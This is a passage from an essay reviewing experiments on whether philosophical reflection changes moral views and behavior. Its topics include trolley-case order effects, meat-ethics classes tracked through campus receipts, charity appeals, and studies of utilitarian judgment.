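Several hypotheses could explain why ethicists act on their views about meat but not about charity. Sympathy for animals may add force to the argument against meat, while a bank transfer involves nothing so vivid. People may also see a large donation as a loss and avoid it, whereas eating a vegetarian dinner means giving up little. Vegetarians are also a recognizable group, with a familiar name and their own dishes on the menu, and outside religious communities there is no equally familiar group for people who give away a tenth of their income. If the size of the sacrifice is the main obstacle, that matters for the last step of the prediction, because accepting the loss of nearly all human resources to digital minds would be a far greater sacrifice than giving up pork.

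How much the gap between judgment and conduct matters for idealized humans depends on its cause. An ethicist who condemns eating beef but eats it anyway may be weak-willed, in which case her judgment is the better guide to what she would want under ideal conditions. Or she may care less about cattle than her answer suggests, and then what she eats tells us more. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations.

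Both surveys are also cross-sectional, so they can't separate the effect of studying ethics from differences in who chooses to study it. Those differences could even hide a benefit. Schwitzgebel and Rust raise the possibility that ethicists would behave worse than other people if moral reasoning hadn't brought their behavior up to average. Experiments that randomly assign students to a class on the ethics of eating meat and then track what they buy avoid this problem.

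### The same dilemmas in a different order

If some ethicists adjust their opinions to fit their habits, philosophers might also adjust their principles to fit verdicts they have just given. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this on philosophers and other academics. Each participant rated several dilemmas, in random order, from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad". One pair was the standard trolley problem ("Switch") and the footbridge case ("Push"). People who saw Switch first tended to accept diverting the trolley and then condemn pushing the man. People who saw Push first tended to condemn the push and then judge Switch more harshly than the other group did, as in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected anyone else.

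At the end, the participants said whether using one person's death as a means of saving several people is better than, worse than or the same as causing that death as a side effect of saving them. People who answer "worse" accept the doctrine of double effect, which many philosophers use to explain why someone may divert the trolley but not push the man. Consequentialists have to reject the doctrine. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first accepted it, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

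The gap was wider when the order of a second pair of cases encouraged the same kind of response. This pair was about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. All respondents had read the same cases by the time they answered. Among philosophers, 70% accepted the doctrine of double effect when the order of both pairs encouraged them to treat the paired cases differently, compared with 28% when it encouraged them to treat the cases alike. Among people with a doctorate and a specialty or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

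The result did not hold up well in a larger experiment with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, reported in Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. This time 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, so the order made almost no difference. This casts doubt on the idea that philosophers' principles generally depend on which puzzle they read first, but it doesn't prove that the earlier effect was a fluke, because the new experiment omitted the moral luck cases and changed some other details.

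The effect on verdicts about particular cases did hold up. Among ethics specialists, 26% gave the two trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. (In some versions of Push, the man fell through a trapdoor instead of being pushed.) People mostly made their answers consistent by thinking worse of diverting the trolley, not by moving toward counting only the lives saved. On a scale where 7 is worst, the average rating of Switch across all participants rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when it came second, while Push was rated just as bad in either position.

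Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to reflect, telling them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and making them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the rest, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. They were less likely to rate the two cases alike (39% compared with 54%) and judged pushing or dropping the man more harshly, so reflection moved them slightly away from judging only by the number of lives saved.

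Wording had an even larger effect than order. In one scenario, 800 people would die of a disease unless officials acted. One program would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Both programs save 200 people on average, so someone who only adds up expected welfare has no reason to prefer either. Yet across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, and 32% did when they described how many would be saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

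### Replies in defense of expert judgment

A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post objected that philosophers who fit a principle to their verdicts are doing what ethical theory requires. Schwitzgebel answered that the problem was the verdicts, which had changed for reasons the philosophers wouldn't endorse. Fitting principles to verdicts is a sensible method only if the verdicts are reasonably stable.

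Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, argues that the early experiments were not a fair test. Philosophers already know the trolley problem and most other people don't, so the two groups were performing different mental tasks. She also distinguishes having better intuitions from using them better. Philosophers' first reactions may be as easy to sway as anyone's, while their skill lies in setting aside the unreliable ones and building theories on considered judgments. Following the philosopher John Rawls, she takes these to be confident, stable judgments about cases that are not especially difficult and are likely to arise in ordinary life, unlike the choice of whether to push a man off a bridge.

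The 2015 experiment partly addresses this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose well-known cases partly to help the philosophers, who could guess what was coming and guard against it. About 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem and double effect before taking part, and the order of the cases affected them no less than the others. But people may misjudge how stable their opinions are, and these subgroups were small. The experiment also did not test whether philosophers correct such errors over months of writing and criticism, which is closer to how idealized humans would reflect.

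Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found some signs of an advantage for experts. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each designed to trigger a different bias. Overall, the wording affected both groups, and the somewhat smaller effect on philosophers could have been due to chance. But in a case where a man could divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman, laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the fisherman, while philosophers' answers showed no significant effect. The evidence for this advantage is weak, because the result would not survive a correction for the number of scenarios tested. Horvath and Wiegmann think researchers may have to establish philosophers' expertise one bias at a time, since nobody can predict without testing which biases philosophers resist.

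## University classes on the ethics of eating meat

Students choose their courses, just as ethics professors choose their field, but teachers can assign the topic students discuss in a given week and then look at what the students do afterward. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer did this with 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Peter Singer, famous for his arguments against eating meat, and Brad Cokelet had both taught the subject and expected students to buy substantially less meat after studying it. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because ethics professors' stricter views on meat had seemed to make little difference to their diets.

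For one week of the term, about half of the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat. Students read "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, and discussed it with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute video advocating vegetarianism, with footage of factory farms, and a third of them said they watched all of it. The control groups spent the week on charity. They read an article by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save the life of someone in poverty, and they could watch a talk about ending hunger. Both groups faced a philosopher's challenge to their habits, and the main difference was the topic.

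### What the receipts measure

Schwitzgebel and colleagues obtained 13,642 receipts from 495 students who paid for food on campus with their ID cards. They counted a purchase as meat if any item in it contained red meat, poultry or seafood. Their main figures cover purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger, to leave out small snacks. In both groups, 52% of these purchases contained meat before the discussions. Afterward the figure was 45% for students who had discussed meat and still 52% for the controls. For purchases of every size, it fell from 28% to 25% among students who had discussed meat and rose from 28% to 29% among the controls.

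These are percentages of purchases, and many of the purchases without meat were not meals. A small sample included several bottles of water, and a chocolate bar with Cheetos and mango slices. A student could lower her percentage without giving up any meat. If 13 of her 25 purchases contain meat, buying four expensive coffees as well lowers her percentage from 52% to 45% (13 of 29). Schwitzgebel and colleagues think some students may have replaced meat with snacks. Switching from beef to chicken would not change a student's percentage, but it would probably make her responsible for the suffering of more animals, because chickens are much smaller than cows.

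A second measure mostly avoided the problem of snacks, and it showed no effect. Every student received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant that had recently started promoting its vegan dishes. Only a third used it, and 10% of those users in each group bought something without meat. If every purchase in the receipts had been a meal, the fall from 52% to 45% would mean that students gave up about one in eight of their meat meals. The same reduction at the restaurant would have raised the share of meatless meals from 10% to about 21%. An effect that large is unlikely, because the true difference between the groups was probably no more than 6 percentage points. Still, the voucher covered only one meal per student, and people may use a free meal to have what they like best.

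The receipts suggest that many students cut back a little on meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues looked closely at the 38 students who bought meat least often after the discussions, and only one seemed to have become a vegetarian since the class.

Opinions changed more clearly. About a week after the discussions, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the controls. On a scale from −3 to +3, the averages were +0.12 and −0.46, so students who had studied the argument were close to neutral on average. The correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and buying meat was weak (−0.13), perhaps partly because a few campus receipts are a poor record of someone's diet.

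Students were not assigned to topics fully at random. In the spring, most were assigned more or less by chance, but the fall process was less systematic. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who chose meat were vegetarians. The share of their students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% for one teaching assistant to 59% for another. A few persuasive teachers could therefore explain much of the overall difference, and the statistical tests on purchases did not allow for this.

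### A film and a pledge

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second experiment, meant to test whether the video or the vegetarian teachers had been essential. This time all the students read Rachels and discussed his argument, and about half of the groups also watched the video in class. Most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians. The analysis covered 730 students, but only 113 of them had usable receipts. Schwitzgebel and colleagues compared these with receipts from 226 students not taking the courses.

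| Group | Purchases with meat, all sizes | Purchases with meat, $4.99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: charity | 27.9% → 28.7% | 51.6% → 51.9% |
| First experiment: meat | 28.1% → 24.8% | 51.6% → 45.3% |
| Second experiment: not in the courses | 30.7% → 30.4% | 52.0% → 53.0% |
| Second experiment: reading and discussion | 29.8% → 25.1% | 50.0% → 46.8% |
| Second experiment: reading, discussion and film | 29.6% → 20.9% | 51.4% → 36.7% |

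Meat purchases fell again, and this time Schwitzgebel and colleagues had announced their main tests in advance. But the comparison students had not signed up for a philosophy course, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected how their diets changed over the term. Among students who weren't shown the film, the fall across all purchases is only just distinguishable from chance, and the fall in larger purchases is not distinguishable from it. The film may have made a big difference to what students bought, but each group had fewer than 60 students with receipts, so a few people's habits could account for much of the gap.

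The film had no visible effect on opinions. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% in the groups that saw it and from 37% to 56% in the groups that didn't. At the end of class, the teaching assistants invited students to pledge anonymously to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, then left the room. In the film groups, 36% pledged, compared with 41% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A third of those who answered the later questionnaire said they had made the pledge and kept it. That is a large share for a student body that Schwitzgebel and colleagues think is less than 5% vegetarian, though it is self-reported.

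### Three years after one talk

The first experiment showed no sign of the effect fading over several weeks, and the pandemic prevented a longer follow-up of the second. The best evidence on how long effects last comes from a different kind of lesson. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, tracked the meals that 213 students at Occidental College in Los Angeles bought on campus. They had randomly assigned some economics classes to hear a 50-minute talk, about half of it on meat and climate change and most of the rest on the health benefits of eating less meat. The speaker ended by urging students to choose plant-based meals, and the students received a list of those available on campus.

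Over three years, the talk lowered the chance that a student's meal contained meat by 5.6 percentage points. The estimated effect was 4.6 points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third. It grew partly because the few students in their final year, who had not responded to the talk, soon graduated. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the effect was steadier, at 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points.

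Accounts of the first year conflict. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues' second paper, the treated students' meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54% and were back near their old level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, a briefing on the same first-year results, describes an effect that was strongest in the first semester but lasted all year. The three-year analysis is probably the better guide, since it covers more than 100,000 meals and compares students' purchases with their own earlier ones and with the control group's on the same dates. But the experiment involved only ten classes, so one or two unusual ones could have influenced the result.

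A vivid talk alone probably would not have such a lasting effect, but the cause may have been habit rather than continued reflection, since a student used to ordering lentils can keep doing so without thinking about why. The talk also gave students a selfish reason to eat less meat, so the result does not show that their moral concern widened.

*Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 102 students watched a video about the environmental costs of animal farming, the ethics of animal farming or, as a control, renewable energy, and then received a free ticket to a formal dinner. About 20% of those who saw a farming video chose the vegan meal, and nobody in the control group did. Neither farming video had a statistically significant effect by itself, and the environmental one seemed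 to work somewhat better. In the other experiment, 73% of people who saw the environmental video used a café voucher for a meatless meal, compared with 29% of the controls, but this result covers only 39 people and one meal each.

### Argument, emotion or example

Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest three ways a class might change what students eat. Students may find the argument convincing or learn new facts from it, they may feel disgust or guilt, or they may start to see vegetarianism as something people like them do. Only the first is close to what people usually mean by reflection.

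Their second experiment counts against the idea that students changed their opinions mainly because the film upset them. Emotion may still have played a role, since a written description of a factory farm can also be upsetting. Meat purchases fell from 30% to 23% among students of vegetarian teaching assistants and from 28% to 23% among students of non-vegetarian ones, so a vegetarian teacher was probably not essential either.

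Social influence was more visible in the pledges. Across the second experiment and four earlier classes, Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that 39% of students pledged if their teaching assistant had said he or she was vegetarian, compared with 22% if the teaching assistant had admitted to eating meat. In the second experiment alone, the share who pledged ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. The students read the same article, so differences in the argument can't explain such a wide range.

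None of these experiments isolated the effect of the moral argument, which would require a comparison group of students who learned the same facts about farms but heard no argument that eating meat is wrong. The talk at Occidental College comes closest because it made no case about animals, and it lowered meat purchases by about as much as Rachels's article did. This suggests that information and encouragement may be enough to reduce meat purchases, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

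Singer and Cokelet were right about the receipts, and the result is more credible because one of the people who analyzed them had expected no effect. To explain why students changed when ethics professors apparently did not, Schwitzgebel has suggested that people mostly match the behavior of those around them. On this view, a class can change a student's idea of what her peers eat, while a professor's colleagues go on eating as before. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has proposed instead that professors already made whatever changes philosophy would inspire when they were students. If Schwitzgebel is right, much of the effect on students is conformity, which would tell us little about what someone would value after thinking alone for a thousand years.

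### Where the arguments already point one way

Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that the typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat. They reasoned that good reflection should move students in that direction if it moved them at all, while on a more contested topic students might move in opposite directions and the changes would cancel out. They also had anecdotal reports that teaching on this topic, unlike others, changes behavior. They assigned only an article against eating meat and left the teaching assistants to raise the other side in discussion.

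These choices were sensible for testing whether a class can affect behavior, but the experiments can't show where open reflection leads, because the researchers picked the direction in advance. If they had chosen a topic on which nearly all the good arguments favored partiality, such as whether parents may read bedtime stories to their own children, a class might have made students more partial. A fairer test would assign strong articles on both sides of a question that divides philosophers and see which way students move.

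The philosophers' agreement may itself be a product of reflection, but it is limited to people who write about eating animals, and it concerns factory farming. Among philosophers generally, omnivorism was the most popular answer in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. The philosophers who do agree also start from very different theories. Singer is a utilitarian, Tom Regan believed that animals have rights, and Christine Korsgaard builds on Kant.

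Rachels's argument does not require impartial welfarism. He argues that modern meat production causes a great deal of suffering and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason to cause it. Someone who accepts this, like the philosophers who reject meat, can still give animals much less weight than people, and can even think that a human life outweighs the suffering of any number of pigs. Impartial welfarists may even be more open to eating some meat than Regan was. If farmers raised animals that had good lives and would not otherwise exist, eating them might increase total welfare, but Regan would still say that killing them violated their rights.

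So a student who was fully persuaded by Rachels could have widened their concern, the first step in the prediction about idealized humans, without taking the second step of summing welfare. The charity groups in the first experiment come closer to testing whether students would accept a real sacrifice for strangers. Unexpectedly, students who had read Singer's article were less inclined to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries (−0.33 on a scale from −3 to +3) than students who had read about meat (+0.04). They were also slightly less likely to call such spending unethical, though that difference could be due to chance.

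Schwitzgebel and colleagues offer several explanations. The students may have resented the challenge, or they may have understood better how much they would have to give up. They may also have started using "luxury" more broadly, since Singer counts $200 a month in restaurants as luxury. The researchers neither asked whether the students planned to give more to charity nor tracked their donations. Still, students in the same courses spent a week on an argument for impartial beneficence and showed no sign of being persuaded.

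### A whole semester

A full course gives students more time to reflect, and often more than one side to consider. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 137 students at the start and end of an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton. The instructor presented arguments for and against various actions and kept his own views private. For comparison, the study also surveyed 62 students taking psychology courses instead.

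The students rated 12 controversial actions that the course covered, from abortion to long vacation flights, on a seven-point scale. The philosophy students' ratings moved about a quarter of a point more than the other students' ratings. Oktar and colleagues counted movement in either direction, so this overall result doesn't show whether students became more impartial. Opinions moved most on eating meat and on buying luxuries instead of donating, and hardly at all on abortion. On meat and luxuries, the students began the semester largely in agreement and ended it more divided. That could mean that reflection drives people apart, but it could also be a stage on the way to a new consensus, because if nearly everyone starts at one end of a scale, any movement will spread them out for a while.

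Students who said they had come to rely less on intuition and emotion changed their views more. Those who said they had come to rely more on deliberation became more confident but did not change their views more. If idealized humans mainly deliberate more, this result gives some reason to expect them to hold their current views more firmly. The evidence is only suggestive, since students chose their own courses and may not have reported their own thinking accurately.

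Oktar and colleagues also cite reviews of business and science ethics courses, which cover 38 and 150 studies and report average effects of 0.29 and 0.48 standard deviations, respectively. The outcomes include noticing ethical problems and giving the answers a profession considers appropriate. Learning to disclose a conflict of interest is useful, but it may not bring a researcher any closer to counting everyone's welfare equally.

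### Arguments for giving to charity

Outside the classroom, several experiments have tested whether philosophical arguments can get people to give money to strangers. These arguments often rely on the idea that distance doesn't matter morally, so they are closer to impartial beneficence than Rachels's article is.

In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020), Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues told American adults that they might win $100 and asked how much of it they would donate to a charity that helps poor children. Some first read a version of Singer's "shallow pond" argument. This group read that a person should save a child drowning in front of them, that a distant child's life matters just as much, and that people care less about distant children because humans evolved in small groups. They pledged $42 on average, compared with $36 for people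 who read no appeal and $46 for people who saw an appeal with a photo of one needy child.

The argument's effect was modest, and it reached statistical significance only because Lindauer and colleagues used a one-sided test, which assumes that an argument won't reduce giving. Participants then rated how far they had a moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty, and the average was 3.3 both for those who had read the argument and for those who had read nothing. The argument may have led people to give more without changing how much responsibility they thought they had.

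Other experiments found effects of a similar size. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, offered people a chance to win $10 and donate part of it. Giving rose by about $1 when people read a story about a child helped by donations. Some philosophical arguments had the same effect, but others did not. For *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, Kirstan Brodie, Schwitzgebel and two colleagues then collected 90 arguments to see which ones worked. Five of the most promising again raised donations by about $1 out of $10. When nearly 9,000 people each read one of the 90, the more effective arguments tended to mention children, describe what a donation would achieve or stress that a small sum could do a lot of good. Other features, including appeals to the equal worth of all people, predicted donations less well.

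This last result is uncertain, because the arguments differed in many ways at once. In an early analysis on his blog, *what types of argument convince people* (2024), Schwitzgebel found that appeals to equality went with the largest donations, but only four arguments included such appeals. People gave slightly less after reading arguments that answered objections, $3.29 compared with $3.45. A reader who had never thought of an objection could reasonably become more doubtful on learning of it, although one might expect careful thinkers to find arguments that answer objections more convincing. A commenter who teaches Singer's work said that some of his students had started giving to charity after reading it, but that those he followed up with had stopped after the semester.

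Stressing how much good a small sum can do may not appeal to people's readiness to add up welfare. In *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025) tested whether the amount of good matters to donors. They gave some people figures that described a highly effective program and others figures that described one with barely any benefit. Both groups donated about the same amount, whereas someone who summed welfare would have given much more readily to the highly effective program. Vieira and colleagues conclude that people did not treat the figures as numerical information.

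## Reflection and sacrificial dilemmas

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone must decide whether to harm one person to save several. The numbers are hard to miss, whereas donors may overlook how much good their money does. The best-known example is the footbridge case, in which most philosophers reject pushing one person to his death to save five. Psychologists have used such dilemmas for over two decades to test whether careful thinking leads people toward utilitarian judgments. Many expected that it would because of the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process account.

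According to Greene, people respond to these cases in two ways. A fast, automatic, emotional response makes them recoil from pushing a man off a bridge, while a slow, deliberate one lets them compare five deaths with one. Accepting the sacrifice usually means overriding the emotional response, so people who think harder should accept it more often. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that some utilitarians, including Peter Singer, have made a similar claim about ethics as a whole. These utilitarians argue that common moral views rest on gut reactions shaped by evolution or by discredited religious ideas, and that careful reflection should lead people to give these views up. If they are right, we have a reason to expect idealized humans to become utilitarians.

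Greene's early evidence fits his account. In a 2001 brain-imaging study, summarized by Spears, Okan and colleagues in *Can induced reflection affect moral decision-making?*, areas involved in cognitive control were active when people accepted the sacrifice, and those people took longer to answer. But later experiments have had mixed results. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) cites 12 papers in which making people think more or less had the effect Greene predicts, and 10 in which it did not. One of the 10 is Greene's own 2008 study, in which a distracting task slowed utilitarian judgments but didn't make them less common.

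### Solving puzzles before a dilemma

Many of these studies use the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the economist Shane Frederick published in 2005. Its three questions include the one about the bat and the ball. One question in a newer version is how many students are in a class if Jerry received both the 15th highest and the 15th lowest mark. Many people answer 30, but the correct answer is 29, because 14 students did better than Jerry and 14 did worse.

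Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, had people take the Cognitive Reflection Test either before or after judging moral dilemmas. Among people who solved at least one question, those who took the test first found utilitarian actions more acceptable. Solving the questions seems to have affected their judgments, since the order should not have mattered if reflective people were already more utilitarian.

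In a second experiment, participants considered incest between consenting adult siblings. A strong argument defending the siblings persuaded participants more than a weak one, but only when they had extra time to think. This is better evidence of reflection, because participants were responding to the quality of an argument. It also bears on welfarism, since welfarists must hold that an act that affects nobody's welfare makes nothing worse. But libertarians and many followers of Kant would defend the siblings too, and participants did not receive a good argument for the other side.

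Spears and colleagues suspected that any demanding task with numbers might have the same effect as the reflection test. They recruited 230 students at the University of Granada and 222 people online. Some took a reflection test, and others answered three questions from the Berlin Numeracy Test, which have no tempting wrong answer. One was how many times, on average, a five-sided die will show an odd number in 50 throws (the answer is 30). Some participants found out when they had made a mistake, received a hint and could try again. If overriding a first reaction makes people more utilitarian, correcting mistakes on the reflection test should have had a larger effect than correcting them on the numeracy test.

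Feedback on the reflection test improved people's scores but had virtually no effect on how utilitarian their answers to the dilemmas were, while feedback on the numeracy test roughly doubled the odds of a more utilitarian answer. These results cover the 406 people who made at least one mistake, whether or not they received feedback. The type of test, the feedback and the difference between the two samples together explained only about 4% of the variation in their answers to the dilemmas. Among the 215 people who received no feedback, scores on both tests predicted utilitarian answers, and a score one standard deviation higher went with nearly twice the odds of a more utilitarian answer.

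Spears and colleagues think that numerical tasks encourage deliberation, but they mention that the tasks might instead draw attention to the numbers in a dilemma. Idealized humans would presumably notice the numbers anyway, so this second effect would be little evidence of what they would conclude.

The dilemmas were also unusually favorable to the utilitarian answer. In one, a parent hiding with other people can smother a crying baby to save the group. In all three, the person deciding would also die if they did nothing, and the victim would die either way. Someone who cared only about their own survival would therefore give the "utilitarian" answer.

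Spears and colleagues cite a later study by Paxton, Greene and a colleague in which high scorers on the reflection test gave more utilitarian answers in both footbridge cases and "white lie" cases. In a white lie case, you might learn that a friend's husband once had a brief affair. Keeping quiet may be the intuitive response, and it also spares her pain. If reflection simply led people away from their first answer, high scorers would be more inclined to tell her, so the finding supports Greene. Spears and colleagues also cite a study in which high scorers tended to see harmful acts as permissible but not required, whereas a utilitarian would say that the act with the best results is required.

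### Caring about the five or not about the one

People may accept a sacrifice because they care a lot about the five, or because harming the one doesn't bother them much. The second reason seems to be common. Many studies have linked psychopathic traits to accepting the sacrifice, and Spears and colleagues cite another that found a link with blood alcohol, even though alcohol doesn't improve reasoning.

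Process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, separates the two motives. Participants judge pairs of similar cases. In one case the harm does a lot of good, such as experimenting on animals to develop a life-saving drug. In the other it does little, such as experimenting on them to develop a cosmetic for smooth skin. The method assumes that a person follows a utilitarian tendency with probability U, accepting harm only when it does enough good. Otherwise, she rejects harm of either kind with probability D, which represents her deontological tendency. This gives two equations:

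- U = share of low-benefit harms rejected − share of high-benefit harms rejected
- D = share of high-benefit harms rejected ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose Anna rejects 90% of the low-benefit harms and Ben rejects 50%, while both reject 40% of the high-benefit ones.

| | Rejects low-benefit harm | Rejects high-benefit harm | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.44 |

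Anna strongly dislikes harm and accepts it only when it does a lot of good, while Ben is less bothered by harm in general. A study that used only the high-benefit cases would still class them as equally utilitarian.

Patil and colleagues show why the distinction matters. They first gave conventional dilemmas to 1,127 people online and 109 in a laboratory. Higher scores on most measures of reasoning were associated with slightly more utilitarian answers, but the combined result was inconclusive. In a brain-scanning study of 50 people, those who gave more utilitarian answers had a thicker cortex in a region associated with reasoning, though this reveals little about how they reached those answers.

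Patil and colleagues then used process dissociation in five studies with a total of 2,125 people. Some participants took reasoning tests or described their own thinking style. Others had earlier played games in which planning ahead works better than repeating whatever last earned a reward. Across these measures, better or more deliberate reasoners had a stronger utilitarian tendency on average, while their deontological tendency was no weaker. Only some of the individual links were statistically significant. They point out that their data are correlational and so can't establish that reasoning causes the stronger utilitarian tendency.

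This is good evidence that utilitarian answers are not just a sign of callousness. But U measures support for an idea most people would accept, that harm is easier to justify when it does more good. A moderate deontologist who thinks some acts are wrong unless the stakes are very high could have a high U. An impartial welfarist goes much further and holds that harming someone matters only because of its effects on welfare.

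Byrd and Conway (2019), in *Not all who ponder count costs*, used the same method in two studies. Scores on arithmetic problems like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test predicted only the utilitarian tendency, while scores on logic problems, such as judging whether an argument with a believable conclusion is valid, predicted both tendencies. When both increase, a person's verdicts may not change. If Anna's U rose from 0.50 to 0.55 and her D from 0.80 to 0.89, she would still reject 40% of the high-benefit harms. These results, together with the finding that philosophers who are interested in numbers are more often consequentialists, suggest that part of the apparent link between reflection and utilitarianism is a link between arithmetic and utilitarianism.

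### Instrumental harm and impartial beneficence

Process dissociation still measures only judgments about harm. Kahane and colleagues argue that this leaves out the core of utilitarianism, which is equal concern for everyone's welfare. Their two-dimensional model treats instrumental harm and impartial beneficence as separate tendencies. To measure both, the researchers started with 94 statements, which philosophers including Singer reviewed. They then tested 77 of these on 960 people online and kept nine.

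One of the four statements about instrumental harm is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if this would provide the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds. One of the five about impartial beneficence is that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure, since one healthy kidney is enough to live on. Participants rate their agreement from 1 to 7.

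If the two tendencies had a common source, people who agreed with one set of statements should usually have agreed with the other. The correlation was only 0.04 in the first sample and 0.14 in a second sample of 282 people. The second group also answered other questions, with these correlations:

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
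| Psychopathic traits | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Share of an imagined $100 bonus given to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | 0.06 | −0.03 |

The last row does not support the idea that thoughtful people are more impartial, though people who enjoy thinking are not necessarily good at it. Few people held views close to utilitarianism. Only 16% averaged 5 or more on impartial beneficence, and about 5% did so on the whole scale.

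The separation is only partial. In the second sample, people who scored higher on impartial beneficence judged footbridge-style sacrifices somewhat less wrong. Spears and colleagues also cite work by Conway, Greene and others in which people who made more utilitarian choices in sacrificial dilemmas reported giving more to charity.

Among 81 people working or studying in moral philosophy, by contrast, the correlation between the two tendencies was 0.75. Studying ethical theory may lead people to connect them, since someone who becomes a utilitarian has a reason to accept both and a committed opponent of utilitarianism may reject both. But Kahane and colleagues deliberately recruited from utilitarian and anti-utilitarian groups, and oversampling both extremes tends to raise a correlation. The correlation was also 0.74 among the graduate students alone. Years spent in philosophy were not significantly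 associated with either tendency, so there is no sign that longer study made people more impartial, although a sample this small could miss a modest effect.

Testing whether reflection causes either tendency requires an experiment. Capraro, Everett and Earp, in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, randomly assigned people to read a short passage in favor of reason or one in favor of emotion or intuition. The passage asked them to rely on that way of thinking as they rated the nine statements. The average ratings were:

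| Participants | Harm: intuition | Harm: reason | Beneficence: intuition | Beneficence: reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 263 | 3.54 | 4.27 | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| 246 | 4.00 | 4.45 | 4.23 | 4.36 |
| 461 | 3.82 | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.28 |

People who relied on reason were more accepting of instrumental harm, by about 0.5 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the other two. Impartial beneficence hardly differed, and with all 970 people combined, the true difference is probably no more than 0.2 points in either direction. The evidence that the passages affected the two tendencies differently was strong in the first and third experiments but fell just short of statistical significance in the second (p = 0.076).

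These experiments had no neutral group, so reason may have made people more accepting of harm, or intuition may have made them less so. Participants could also easily guess what the passages were for. Someone who has just read that logic leads to better decisions may conclude that the "logical" answer is to agree with harming one person to help several. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, criticizes the older idea that barely noticeable cues easily sway judgments. The instructions in these experiments had the opposite problem of being too explicit. Capraro and colleagues reply that less obvious methods, such as time pressure, have had similar effects on judgments about sacrifice. This is only partly reassuring, because those methods have a mixed record.

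### Thinking about reasons

Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, got a different result in three experiments by asking people to think of reasons for their own choices instead of telling them that reason is a good guide. In ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, following the moral norm means doing nothing, so a person who is reluctant to act in general will seem to care about the norm. The researchers also addressed this problem.

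Their 48 dilemmas included norms that forbid an action, such as "do not lie", and norms that call for one, such as "help those in need". The good and bad consequences of acting also varied. They then used a statistical method called the CNI model to estimate how much people's answers depended on consequences (C), norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Gawronski and Ng add in *Beyond Trolleyology* that the dilemmas used with this model, unlike the trolley problem, are plausible and based on real events.

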